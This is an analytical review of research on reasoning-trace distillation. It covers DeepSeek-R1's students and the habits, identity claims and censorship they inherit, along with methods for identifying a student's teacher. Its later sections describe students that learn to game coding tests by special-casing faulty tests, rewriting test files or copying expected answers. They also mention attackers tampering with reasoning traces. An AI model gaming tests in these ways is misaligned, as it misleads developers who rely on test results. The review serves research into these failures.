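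What a student learns from "answer-only" training therefore depends on how much the answer contains. A student that sees only "24" gets no method, while one that sees a full explanation gets the method but usually not the false starts and second thoughts that came before it. The second student should learn more about solving such problems than about how its teacher searches for a solution. A longer answer also has more room for the turns of phrase that researchers use to identify a student's teacher. Some of the studies above used single-letter answers and others used written solutions, so the benefits they found from adding a trace can't be compared directly.

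## The DeepSeek-R1 distilled models: reasoning habits, stated identity and censorship

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide their models' raw reasoning traces, but DeepSeek let anyone read R1's. In January 2025, it released R1 along with six student models trained on long traces. Researchers have since looked for several of R1's traits in these students, including its turns of phrase, its name and its refusal to discuss Chinese politics.

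DeepSeek did not release a matching student trained on the same answers without the reasoning traces, so studies of the six distilled models cannot measure how much more behavior the traces transferred. The training data gives some clues about what came through the traces.

### The students and their training data

Each student started as an open Qwen model from Alibaba or an open Llama model from Meta. The table, from DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also gives each student's average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%.

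| Student | Starting model | AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 |

DeepSeek trained all six students by supervised fine-tuning alone, with two or three passes over 804,745 examples. Only the largest student started from a model that had already been trained as an assistant. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

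| Domain | Examples | Average tokens | Share of all tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 395,285 | 6,094 | 56 |
| Code | 211,129 | 7,436 | 36 |
| Science and technology | 10,124 | 4,929 | 1 |
| Logic | 10,395 | 2,739 | 1 |
| General | 177,812 | 1,420 | 6 |

DeepSeek reports that about 600,000 of these are reasoning examples. For each question, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only correct ones. It also threw out traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

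The other 200,000 or so examples cover writing, factual questions, translation, some software engineering and what DeepSeek calls "self-cognition", a term that usually refers to questions about the model itself. DeepSeek took part of this material from the training data of its general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3. For some of the tasks, V3 wrote a trace before the answer, but simple messages such as "hello" got an answer with no trace, so the students' training data included some answer-only examples.

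An intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples in the training set, although DeepSeek describes the whole set as generated with R1. DeepSeek then trained both the final R1 and the six students on the full set. R1 afterwards went through another round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs instead of copying text. This round was partly meant to make R1 more helpful and less harmful. The students could not have learned from this data anything that R1 acquired only in that round.

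### Openings, second thoughts and mixed languages

R1's chatty reasoning style is partly DeepSeek's design. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and that model tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. Annotators rewrote some of its traces as a conversational first-person monologue, and a language model rewrote more of them to match. DeepSeek says that R1's vivid reasoning mainly reflects "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". One sample trace opens with "Alright, so I'm trying to solve this problem" and another with "Okay, I need to create a Python class".

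The students open their traces in much the same way. When asked for help with identity theft, the 8-billion-parameter Llama student began several traces with "Okay, so I'm trying to figure out" (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025, *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*).

The students also picked up the teacher's habit of reconsidering its reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark the points where this family of models reconsiders. R1-Zero hardly used "wait" early in its training and used it much more after about 8,000 steps, as reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. The students learned the word from text instead. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) print a trace in *From Reasoning to Answer* in which a student simplifies an expression to 6r² − 4r, writes "Wait, but hold on a second", and checks which form the problem asked for.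 Students trained on a later version of R1 also picked up its habit of jumping between untested ideas.

These habits probably came through the traces, because R1's final answers contain little of them. When DeepSeek prepared its first training examples, it had a model turn each trace into a clean solution and told it to avoid colloquial language. In a sample from the later data, the trace is full of "hmm" and "wait a second", while the answer begins "To solve the problem, we need to find". A student trained only on such answers would have had very few examples of these habits to copy, though this is an inference from the data, since nobody has trained one.

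Language mixing looks like another inherited habit, but the evidence is weaker. For *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) gave several models 500 mathematics problems in Chinese and counted switches between Chinese and English, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Problems with a switch (%) | Switches per problem | Tokens per switch |
|---|---|---|---|
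| R1 | 27.1 | 4.39 | 688 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 23.6 | 2.46 | 1,129 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.2 | 1.94 | 1,292 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (before distillation) | 14.8 | 1.98 | 668 |

The Qwen student mixed languages on more problems than its starting model did, but it also wrote nearly twice as much per problem. Per token, it switched only about half as often as before distillation, so the increase may not mean that it learned the habit from the teacher. DeepSeek had also tried to remove mixed-language traces from the training data, although a filter might miss a single English term in a Chinese sentence. Li and colleagues give no figure for the Llama student before distillation. None of the four models switched languages when the problems were in English.

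### A student that calls itself DeepSeek-R1

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) includes a student model's response to a question that links Tiananmen Square to "virtual citizen credits". Instead of reasoning, the trace contains the statement "I'm DeepSeek-R1, an AI assistant independently developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek" and a referral to the official documentation. A refusal follows the trace.

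The name appears in a trace, but that doesn't prove that a teacher's identity passes through its traces, because the passage contains no reasoning. It greets the user and reads like a stock answer to "Who are you?", the kind one would expect in the self-cognition examples. If those examples had no traces, as with "hello", the student learned its name from ordinary answers and then produced one of them where its reasoning should have been. DeepSeek doesn't specify in its paper whether the examples had traces.

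It is also unclear how the student learned this particular name. Self-cognition examples reused from V3 would presumably have named V3, so DeepSeek must have edited them or added new ones. DeepSeek therefore probably chose the name, and the student did not have to infer it from how its teacher reasons. Training another student on the same data without the self-cognition examples would show whether the traces alone can pass on the name.

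Naseh and colleagues give this self-description as a single example and did not measure how often students name themselves. Measuring that would also require a reliable figure for the teacher, whose account of its own origins can change. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) describes a case where someone told R1 a story about a fictional AI called John, then asked R1 about its own development. R1 stated in both its trace and its answer that OpenAI had made it.

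A student that names OpenAI could therefore be copying R1, but it could also have learned the claim before distillation. DeepSeek says the web pages used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and the training data for the Qwen and Llama models may have included similar pages.

### R1's censorship in its students

R1 refuses many questions about Chinese politics that other models answer, even when users run it on their own computers. To study this, Naseh and colleagues collected questions on sensitive topics from Reddit and Twitter and had GPT-4o write more. They removed any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, then kept only the 10,030 that R1 censored.

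When R1 censors a prompt, it leaves the trace empty and gives either a stock statement favorable to the Chinese government (97.3% of cases) or a flat refusal (2.7%). The researchers gave the same prompts to all six students, to V3, and to QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. The table shows the percentage of prompts on which each model gave a stock statement or a refusal.

| Model | After an empty trace | After some text in the trace | Total |
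|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | — | — | 13.40 |
| QwQ-32B | — | — | 0.13 |

R1 censors 100% of these prompts because they were selected for that, and almost any other model would score lower on them. But selection can't explain a fall to 0.3%. When the researchers wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, without filtering them by R1's response, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics and more than 90% of the questions on 86.

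So the students have almost none of R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues suspect that the little that remains comes from a few censored examples in the training data. The student that introduced itself as DeepSeek-R1 refused in the same two sentences that R1 uses. Most of the students' cases of censorship concern Tiananmen Square, as do most of QwQ's 13 refusals, so some of the Qwen students' cases may not come from R1.

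So little of the censorship may have passed on because the students' data was mostly mathematics and code, with few occasions for it. R1 may also have acquired much of the behavior in its last round of reinforcement learning, after the data was created. V3's rate of 13% fits the second explanation because it suggests that an earlier DeepSeek model censored far less than R1 does. However, DeepSeek has not described how R1 came to censor.

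Naseh and colleagues also tested whether distillation can transfer censorship. They took 1,000 reasoning examples from an earlier study, added a few questions about Taiwan with R1's censored responses, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the mixture. With 30 added examples, the student gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan (95.5%). With 10 added examples, the rate was 82%, but it was 98.5% when all 10 answers used the same refusal.

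The added examples had empty traces, so the student must have learned to censor from the answers. ChatGPT's imitators learned some of its refusals in the same way in 2023. The experiment included no student trained on censored responses with written traces, so it doesn't show whether a trace would have made the transfer stronger or weaker.

The training had side effects. The student scored 81.2% on MATH-500, compared with 84.6% for a student trained without the added examples, but did no worse on two other benchmarks. Censorship spread to other Chinese political topics. The student also answered ordinary science questions without writing a trace more often, much like the students that stopped writing traces after training on answers alone.

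Thirty examples were about 3% of that training set. The same share of DeepSeek's data would be more than 23,000 examples. With that many, the six students would probably censor much more than they do. The released students' low censorship rates therefore seem to reflect what DeepSeek put in the data, and are poor evidence that censorship is hard to distill.

### How long to reason

A student model can copy the style of its teacher's deliberation without learning when to deliberate. The January 2026 study *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* compared the length of each model's reasoning traces with the time people took to solve the same problems, which included arithmetic, syllogisms and everyday judgments about cause and effect.

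The paper measured the correlation between how much a model writes on a problem and how long people take to solve it. This averaged 0.640 for R1, 0.341 for the six students and 0.534 for assistant versions of the models the students came from. The students were still more accurate than those assistants, at 90.0% against 85.7%. The paper also compared the pattern of trace lengths across problems with R1's. The students' correlation with R1 was 0.32, no higher than the assistants' 0.39.

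The paper concludes that the students learned to write at length but not to concentrate effort where R1 does. According to the paper, this is because reinforcement learning rewarded R1 for reasoning that led to correct answers, while the students learned to reproduce every token of a trace, useful or not.

According to DeepSeek's list, five of the six students started from versions without assistant training, although the paper describes the assistants as the students' models before distillation. The fall from 0.534 to 0.341 therefore does not measure how much distillation changed any of those five.

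The models in the study always generated the most probable next token, which may also have affected the result. DeepSeek avoids this setting because it makes long-reasoning models repeat themselves more often. If a student got stuck in a loop on an easy problem, its trace would be long and the correlation would fall. R1 ran under the same setting, but smaller models may be more prone to loops.

The paper also reports that students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the assistants, and that they multiply their length by a fixed factor however hard the problem is. A fixed factor can't explain the lower correlation, because the study correlates the logarithms of trace length and human time. Multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to each logarithm, which leaves the correlation unchanged. The factor describes averages, and the students must have changed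 their lengths unevenly on individual problems.

### Refusals settled in the first sentence

Yamaguchi and colleagues found a similar weakness in how a student decides whether to refuse a harmful request. They picked 32 prompts on which the 8-billion-parameter Llama student sometimes complied and sometimes refused, depending on the trace it wrote. They then cut each trace after its first sentence, its second and so on, and had the student finish it ten times from each point. If all ten endings agreed, the student had already made its decision by that point.

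For many of these prompts, the outcome was settled after one sentence. With gpt-oss-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies before answering, it was settled more gradually. The table shows how three first sentences affected responses to the identity-theft request. Each score is an average over 15 completions, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance).

| First sentence of the trace, shortened | Llama-8B student | Qwen-7B student |
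|---|---|---|
| Someone is asking me how to commit identity theft | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| I'm trying to figure out how to educate someone on identity theft | 0.18 | 0.58 |

The sentences came from the Llama student's own traces but had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that both students inherited these associations from R1. The training data may explain the associations. "I'm trying to figure out" is close to how DeepSeek's sample mathematics trace begins, and in the mathematics data such an opening always led to a solution. A student that starts this way may carry on solving. The third sentence fits this explanation less well, since it has the same opening but the Llama student usually refused.

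These results and the trace lengths both suggest that students copied the form of deliberation more than its function. For refusals, though, Yamaguchi and colleagues did not test R1, whose refusals may also be settled in the first sentence. Comparing the students with gpt-oss-20B doesn't isolate the effect of distillation either, because that model had explicit safety training and DeepSeek documents none for the students.

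When the students solve problems, their traces clearly do affect their answers. Zhang and colleagues tested three of the students with their normal reasoning and with a short trace saying they had already finished thinking. On MATH-500, reasoning raised the students' accuracy by about 10%, compared with about 5% for R1. In another experiment, changing a student's internal activations at key points in the trace could flip its final answer.

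## Identifying a student's teacher from traces and from answers

R1's students reproduce its turns of phrase, so an outsider might be able to tell from text alone which model taught them. Companies that sell access to their models want a test for this, because it could reveal that a competitor trained on their outputs. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed one that identifies R1 almost perfectly from its traces and almost never from its answers alone. The experiment measured something other than how much traces and answers pass on, though its result looks like strong evidence that traces pass on more.

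### Comparing a student with its earlier self

An auditor first collects responses from several candidate teachers to the same questions. The auditor then measures ℓ, the average loss per token, on each response for the student and for a reference model, ideally the student as it was before distillation. The score for a response is the difference between the two:

score = ℓ(reference) − ℓ(student)

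A positive score means the student predicts the text better than its earlier version did. In this invented example, the student trained on responses from teacher A.

| Candidate | Loss before training | Loss after training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

B's text is easier to predict, even after training, so an auditor who looked only at the finished student would pick B. The scores point to A because training improved the student's predictions of A's text more. A score of 0.30 means that the student gives A's tokens, on average, about 1.35 times the probability that its earlier version gave them.

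Rawat and colleagues combine the scores from many questions in two ways. The first averages each candidate's scores. The second sorts each candidate's scores from highest to lowest, then compares the candidates' best scores, their second-best scores, and so on. "Per-sample accuracy" is the share of these comparisons in which the true teacher scores highest. Despite the name, the scores in a comparison usually come from different questions.

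### Tests with known teachers

In a controlled test, Rawat and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics responses from three teachers, using about 1,000 responses at a time. Two of the teachers, Qwen-3-8B and gpt-oss-120B, wrote reasoning traces, while Llama-3.3-70B wrote ordinary worked solutions. Combining the four models with the three teachers and two sets of questions made 24 students, and the researchers kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. They cut every response to 2,048 tokens in both training and testing so that length would not reveal the teacher.

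The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students, using questions from whichever set the student had not trained on. Loss without the reference model picked the right teacher for only two students.

A student's teacher could be identified very early in training. Rawat and colleagues checked a 1.5-billion-parameter student of each teacher after every 16 examples. The first 16 left the students unchanged because the learning rate starts near zero, but after 32 examples, and only one effective update, the method identified all three teachers. A student can't have learned much mathematics from so few examples, so a teacher can be identifiable long before it has passed on much skill.

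Identifying the teacher also depends on how it was told to write. When Llama-3.3 followed special formatting instructions that the auditor didn't know about, the method identified it as the teacher of only two of four students. The method identified it for a third student when the auditor first showed each candidate teacher some of the student's responses to imitate.

Rawat and colleagues then tested the method on seven public models: the six R1 students and s1.1-32B, which another group had trained on R1's output. The ten candidate teachers included R1, o1, o3, three Claude models and QwQ-32B-Preview. The method identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models with both sets of questions, even though DeepSeek has not published the questions it used in training.

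The result also holds for models that have changed since distillation. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, applied the same method to 12 models that other developers had made by training two of the R1 students further. On mathematics questions, the method identified R1 as the teacher of all 12.

### R1's traces and R1's answers

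For the seven public models, Rawat and colleagues also ran the test with R1's final answers in place of its full output.

| Text used to represent R1 | Models matched to R1 | Per-sample accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and answers, cut to 2,048 tokens | 7 of 7 | 97.2% |
| Final answers only | 0 of 7 | 0.5% |

They conclude that an auditor needs the teacher's traces to identify it reliably. That is a fair conclusion about this method, but the result doesn't show how closely a student trained on R1's answers alone would resemble R1. All seven models had trained on R1's traces, and only the text used to examine them changed.

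The comparison is also uneven. On these questions R1's full output averaged 3,578 words, while its final answers averaged 225. The limit of 2,048 tokens would usually cut a response off before the answer began, so the text labeled "traces and answers" was nearly all trace. Apparently only R1's traces were removed, and other candidates that write out their reasoning, such as QwQ and gpt-oss-120B, kept theirs.

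This probably explains why accuracy fell so far below the 10% expected from guessing among ten candidates. Distillation taught the students to write long traces, which must have improved their predictions of other models' traces, especially those that reconsider earlier steps in a similar way. It would have improved their predictions of polished answers much less. The score for an answer could even be negative, because a distilled student has learned to produce a trace right after the question, while the answer-only text goes straight to a finished solution. R1's answers were compared with other models' traces, so the scores partly reflected what kind of text each candidate supplied. Rawat and colleagues mention a similar problem with o1, whose score is too low because OpenAI hides its traces.

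Sorting the scores can make the result more extreme. Suppose R1's answers score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 on three questions, and another model's traces score 0.20, 0.40 and 0.15. R1 scores higher on the third question. But sorting both sets pairs 0.30 with 0.40, 0.10 with 0.20 and 0.05 with 0.15, so R1 scores lower in all three pairs.

Jang and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they tried the method on general conversation prompts. R1 had the highest score on 36% of individual prompts but won only 6.3% of the sorted comparisons, and the method identified R1 as the teacher for none of the 12 models. Jang and colleagues' own method, which compares sequences of parts of speech in the models' writing, identified R1 as the teacher for all 12 on the same prompts. An accuracy of 0.5% is therefore poor evidence that R1 left no mark on its students' answers.

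Scoring all ten candidates on their final answers would be a fairer test. If R1 then came first, the failure would be mostly due to comparing answers with traces. If R1 still did no better than chance, its answers would be hard to tell from those of other models, at least with this method.

### A teacher that writes no traces

Choosing the best match among several candidates is easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher. For the harder decision, Rawat and colleagues required the top candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on both sets of questions. They set the threshold using other students.

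| Teacher | Average words per response | Students matched to the right teacher | Students that passed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 5,708 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,033 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 403 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

The method matched all seven of Llama's students to the right teacher, but for six of them the lead over the runner-up was too small. So worked solutions without a separate trace did leave a recognizable mark, though a fainter one by this measure.

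The reasoning teachers wrote more than Llama, but that probably doesn't explain why the leads of Llama's students were small. The word counts in the table come from one of the two sets of questions and describe the full responses. Cutting the responses to 2,048 tokens removed much of the difference in length. The score is also an average per token, so a longer text does not automatically get a higher one. Extra length does make the average less noisy, which could help explain why the leads of Llama's students were uncertain, but not why they were small.

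Jang and colleagues provide better evidence that length is not the whole explanation. They used only the first 2,000 characters of each response, which made typical responses from the three teachers almost equally long. They measured how far training had moved each student toward its own teacher's sentence patterns, compared with those of the other candidate teachers. The average was 0.184 for Llama's students, 0.170 for Qwen's and 0.132 for gpt-oss's. By this measure, Llama, the teacher without traces, influenced its students at least as strongly as the others did. Llama has some very regular habits, such as numbering its steps in headings, which Rawat and colleagues found in all 200 responses they checked.

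How well the students could already predict a teacher's responses may matter more than the length of those responses. Before training, they could presumably predict ordinary worked solutions fairly well, so Llama's responses left little room for improvement. Training on them would also have improved the students' predictions of similar solutions from Gemma, the fourth candidate, which would shrink Llama's lead. Long traces were less familiar and left more room for improvement. This is a guess based on three teachers. Training students on Qwen-3-8B's responses with its reasoning mode on and off could test it.

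The count of one in seven also depends on the threshold. A threshold fitted to the 19 controlled students classified 85.5% of cases correctly for those students, but only 53.6% for the seven public models. When Jang and colleagues repeated the controlled mathematics test, 11 of the 19 students passed, down from 13.

### Marks left by answers and summaries

Other studies have identified teachers from students that never trained on long traces. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa and colleagues trained GPT-2 on text from five teachers and used a simple classifier to guess the teacher from the student's sentence patterns. The classifier was right roughly 55% to 70% of the time for students trained to write summaries and about 50% to 70% for students trained on short reasoning chains and answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. The tasks were different, so these figures don't measure what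 the reasoning added, but they show that the classifier could identify teachers well above chance from students trained only on summaries.

*Who's Behind the Text?* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined six public student models with known teachers from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Its method identified the correct family for all six, attributing between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to it. Because the teachers' raw traces are hidden, at least some of these students probably trained on final answers or summaries.

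Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained one group of students on a Qwen model's reasoning and another on reference answers to the same questions. Chen and Du then measured how well each student predicted the Qwen model's reasoning. A score from a single question ranked a student of the Qwen model above one from the other group only 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Combining the evidence from 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. The experiment shows how to detect distillation, but it doesn't measure how much of a teacher's behavior passes through its answers, because the reference answers did not come from the Qwen model and the second group therefore had no teacher.

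Some of o1's habits can also pass to a student that is never trained on o1's raw traces. Rawat and colleagues noticed that o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside the basic English set, such as special bullets and mathematical symbols. They trained four students on o1's responses to 1,000 questions. Each example was OpenAI's summary of the reasoning followed by the final answer.

To test for the habit, they took new o1 responses and made a copy of each, replacing every special character with a plain code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet. They compared how much training had improved each student's predictions of the two versions. The improvement was larger for the original versions in all four students, by 0.057 to 0.073 per token. For nine Llama and Gemma models not thought to have trained on o1's output, the difference was mostly close to zero, and the largest was 0.037.

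The nine comparison models were public releases, not students the researchers had trained on another teacher's mathematics, so the test may respond to any teacher that uses many special characters. R1 showed a much larger difference, 0.94, but its reference model was an earlier and much smaller DeepSeek model, so many things besides o1 could have caused the difference. Rawat and colleagues treat the characters as a clue rather than proof. Even for the four students that certainly trained on o1's output, the experiment doesn't show whether they picked up the characters from the summaries or from the answers.

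## A test-gaming habit learned from correct solutions

It is more serious for a student to copy its teacher's habit of cheating, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, than to copy mostly harmless habits like bullet points or favorite openings. Developers usually guard against this by checking the teacher's answers and discarding the bad ones. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a LessWrong post, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) describe a case where this didn't work. They trained a model only on code that did not cheat, and afterwards it cheated more often.

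### Passing a test without solving the problem

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure of success without doing what the measure is supposed to check. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) define it exactly in *Countdown-Code*, where a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target and can also edit the file that tests its solution. R_proxy is 1 if the test file reports success, and R_true is 1 if the arithmetic is right. A response is a reward hack when

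R_proxy = 1 and R_true = 0

For example, the model can rewrite the test file so that it always reports success.

Azarbal and colleagues define a hack more loosely, as any program with a special case written to pass a faulty test. Each of their problems comes with several visible tests, one of which is wrong. One problem asks for the smallest of three numbers, and the faulty test expects 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. A correct program returns 0 and fails that test. A hack adds a line that returns 20 for exactly those inputs. The model was trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and received no reward, so "reward hacking" here refers only to the kind of code it wrote.

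### Honest code from a teacher told to cheat

The teacher and the main student were both OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. To produce the training data, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the teacher to pass the tests, even if that meant special-casing, or get no reward. Another language model judged that 28% of the responses gamed the tests.

The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and randomly kept one of the honest ones, dropping problems that had none. They then read through many of the remaining programs and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples, each with a short trace followed by a program.

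They trained two students on these same responses. For one, they kept the prompt that had produced each response, including the encouragement to game the tests. For the other, they deleted the encouragement and left only the coding problem, a step they call re-contextualization. They also trained students on responses that did game the tests. They then tested all the students on new problems from the same collection, with and without the encouragement.

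| Code in the training data | Encouraging prompt during training | Test gaming after training |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Kept | Less than before training |
| Honest | Removed | Significantly more than before training |
| Gamed | Kept | Slightly more than with honest code and no prompt |
| Gamed | Removed | The most |

The first two rows are the main result. The traces and programs were identical, so only the missing prompt can explain why one student gamed the tests less and the other more.

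The difference between the second and third rows is less striking than it looks, because a student trained on gamed code with the encouraging prompt can learn to game tests when told to without learning to do so unprompted. It is fairer to compare honest code without the prompt to gamed code without the prompt, which produced more gaming.

The researchers checked that none of the programs behind the title's "perfect labels" special-cased a test, but this doesn't guarantee that every program worked. One of the ten randomly chosen examples in the post is meant to count the swaps of neighboring items needed to move all the zeros in a list to the front, but it returns 0 for the list [1, 0], which needs one swap. Ordinary bugs like this don't teach a student to cheat, but they make "honest" a more accurate description of the training data than "correct".

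A missed hack or two could matter in a set of only 146 examples. However, the researchers had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version of the task, where the model reasoned and then picked one of two programs. They knew in advance which one was the hack, so they did not need a judge.

### Traces that consider cheating

The traces are the most likely source of the habit. The researchers found that 50% of them mention the test cases, 32% state an intention to pass them, and 20% point out that one is wrong. In the problem about the smallest of three numbers, the trace points out that the expected answer of 20 is wrong. It then raises the option of adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations if required", but the plan is to write the correct logic first. The resulting program is a single line that returns the minimum, without the workaround.

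Not all of these traces show an intention to cheat. In one, the model promises that its solution will pass every test, as any programmer might, and shows no sign of having noticed the faulty test. Azarbal and colleagues classed seven of the ten random examples as innocent, one as borderline and two as suspicious. In one of the suspicious traces, the model plans to cheat. Asked to write a program that returns the largest of three numbers, it sees that a test expects 10 when the largest is 30. It decides to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the tests, but the program it then writes always returns the largest.

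The loss function may explain why deleting the prompt matters so much. Suppose, using invented figures, that GPT-4o-mini gives a particular word about passing the tests a probability of 0.30 when the prompt demands it and 0.03 when the prompt doesn't. The loss on that word is then 1.2 with the prompt and 3.5 without it. The student has less to learn when the prompt already accounts for much of the talk about tests. Once the prompt is deleted, the student has to learn to bring up the tests unprompted. Training on the honest program probably changes the student less, because GPT-4o-mini would often have written one anyway.

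A student that thinks more often about satisfying the tests will presumably act on the thought more often, since models tend to write answers that fit their reasoning. The 146 training examples show the thought followed by honest code, but they may be too few to keep the student from acting on it.

Anthropic's inoculation prompting applies the same principle in the opposite direction. Anthropic trained models on code that games tests, but included an instruction to game the tests in every training prompt. When tested without the instruction, the models wrote correct solutions. In both experiments, the student's default behavior after training depended on how much of that behavior the training prompt had already called for.

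In comments on the post, Turner concludes more broadly that training strengthens the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer itself. The experiment supports this only for written reasoning. A student can learn to produce the same words through a different internal process, so the result doesn't show that training strengthened the computation that led the teacher to write them.

### The same data in other models

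The researchers also trained three other OpenAI models on GPT-4o-mini's honest responses. With the encouraging prompt removed, GPT-4o gamed the tests more after training. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often gamed them before training, did so less.

This difference fits the explanation above. If a model already games tests often, it has little to learn from reasoning about them, but the honest code at the end differs from what it would have written. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, the reasoning was apparently the new part. The researchers did not test this directly. One way to do so would be to train one model to several starting rates of gaming and then give each version the same data.

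In all four models, training without the prompt led to more gaming than training with it. Azarbal and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely subliminal explanation. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a teacher's trait through data unrelated to that trait, and they expected it to fail when teacher and student are different base models. Anthropic has reported subliminal transfer through code and reasoning traces, so honest programs could in principle pass on a tendency that no reader would notice in them. But the effect also appeared in students whose base model differed from the teacher's, so at least some of it probably came from content a reader can see. It was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where subliminal learning may have added to it.

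GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence because its gaming increased. For the two GPT-4.1 models, the only sign of an effect is that gaming fell less after training without the prompt than with it. That difference could also arise if training with the prompt is unusually good at reducing gaming, because it shows the student honest responses to an instruction to cheat.

The test with other models also doesn't separate the trace from the code, because visible content can be in either. The program that finds the largest of three numbers compares them one by one, although Python has a built-in function for this. According to its trace, the teacher considered the built-in function but decided against it because of the faulty test. The program is correct, but its form still reflects the teacher's attention to the tests. A student could hardly learn to cheat from one such program, but many such programs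 might have some effect.

Filtering for honest code might also have contributed. It removes problems on which the teacher nearly always cheats, where an honest example would teach the student most. Choosing from ten responses per problem reduces this bias, because a single honest response is enough to keep a problem. The bias can't explain the difference between the two main students, since both trained on the same problems.

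### When removing the cheating is enough

Khalifa and colleagues found that filtering worked well with a teacher that had not been told to cheat. They collected about 16,000 responses from OpenAI's o4-mini, with summaries of its reasoning, and kept the 15,599 that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those were hacks, because the model had occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a solution.

Students trained on this data still cheated on almost none of the problems. But several soon began to cheat when reinforcement learning later rewarded them for passing the tests, and Khalifa and colleagues measured a final cheating rate of over 96% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When they removed the hacks from the data before fine-tuning and repeated the same reinforcement learning, that student's cheating rate stayed near zero and it solved about 78% of the problems legitimately.

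The most obvious difference is in the teachers' prompts. GPT-4o-mini wrote all of its responses under pressure to pass the tests, and many of the traces that survived the filter still showed that pressure. o4-mini had no such instruction, so its honest responses probably contained much less reasoning about cheating. Its summaries may also have left some of it out. But the two studies used different tasks and students, and Khalifa and colleagues did not vary the teacher's prompt.

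Removing a hacked example also removes its trace, so *Countdown-Code* can't show whether the students learned to cheat from the reasoning or from the code. It does provide better evidence of a general tendency to cheat. After reinforcement learning on the number game, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also cheated on ordinary programming problems, in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, compared with 3% before any of this training. It used a different trick there, copying expected answers into its code instead of editing the test file. Azarbal and colleagues tested their students only on the kind of problem used in training, so those students may have learned a habit limited to that task.

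They say the mechanism they found is almost certainly not why the most advanced models game tests today. But they worry that any training that makes a model think more about gaming tests could also make it game them more, even if the developer catches every hack. An attacker could exploit a similar effect by tampering with traces while leaving every answer correct.

### The missing student trained on code alone

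All of these students trained on traces, so to measure the extra transfer from traces, the researchers would need another student trained on the same 146 problems and programs, with the traces deleted and the encouraging prompt removed. Several readers of the post asked for this comparison, and some predicted that most of the increase would disappear. Azarbal agreed that the comparison would be very informative.

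Nobody appears to have published the result. Azarbal noted that in a later experiment by others, stricter filtering of the reasoning reduced the misalignment passed to the student but did not eliminate it. She said it would still be ideal to try removing the reasoning altogether. The remaining effect could have come from the answers, from suspicious reasoning the filter missed, or from subliminal signals in reasoning that looked innocent.

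Azarbal later worked on recontextualization, a method meant to reduce gaming. It generates responses under a prompt that discourages misbehavior or doesn't mention it, then trains the model as if they answered a more permissive prompt. She reports that this reduces gaming even when the test prompt encourages it. The method changes the prompt paired with each response, so it doesn't answer the question about code alone.

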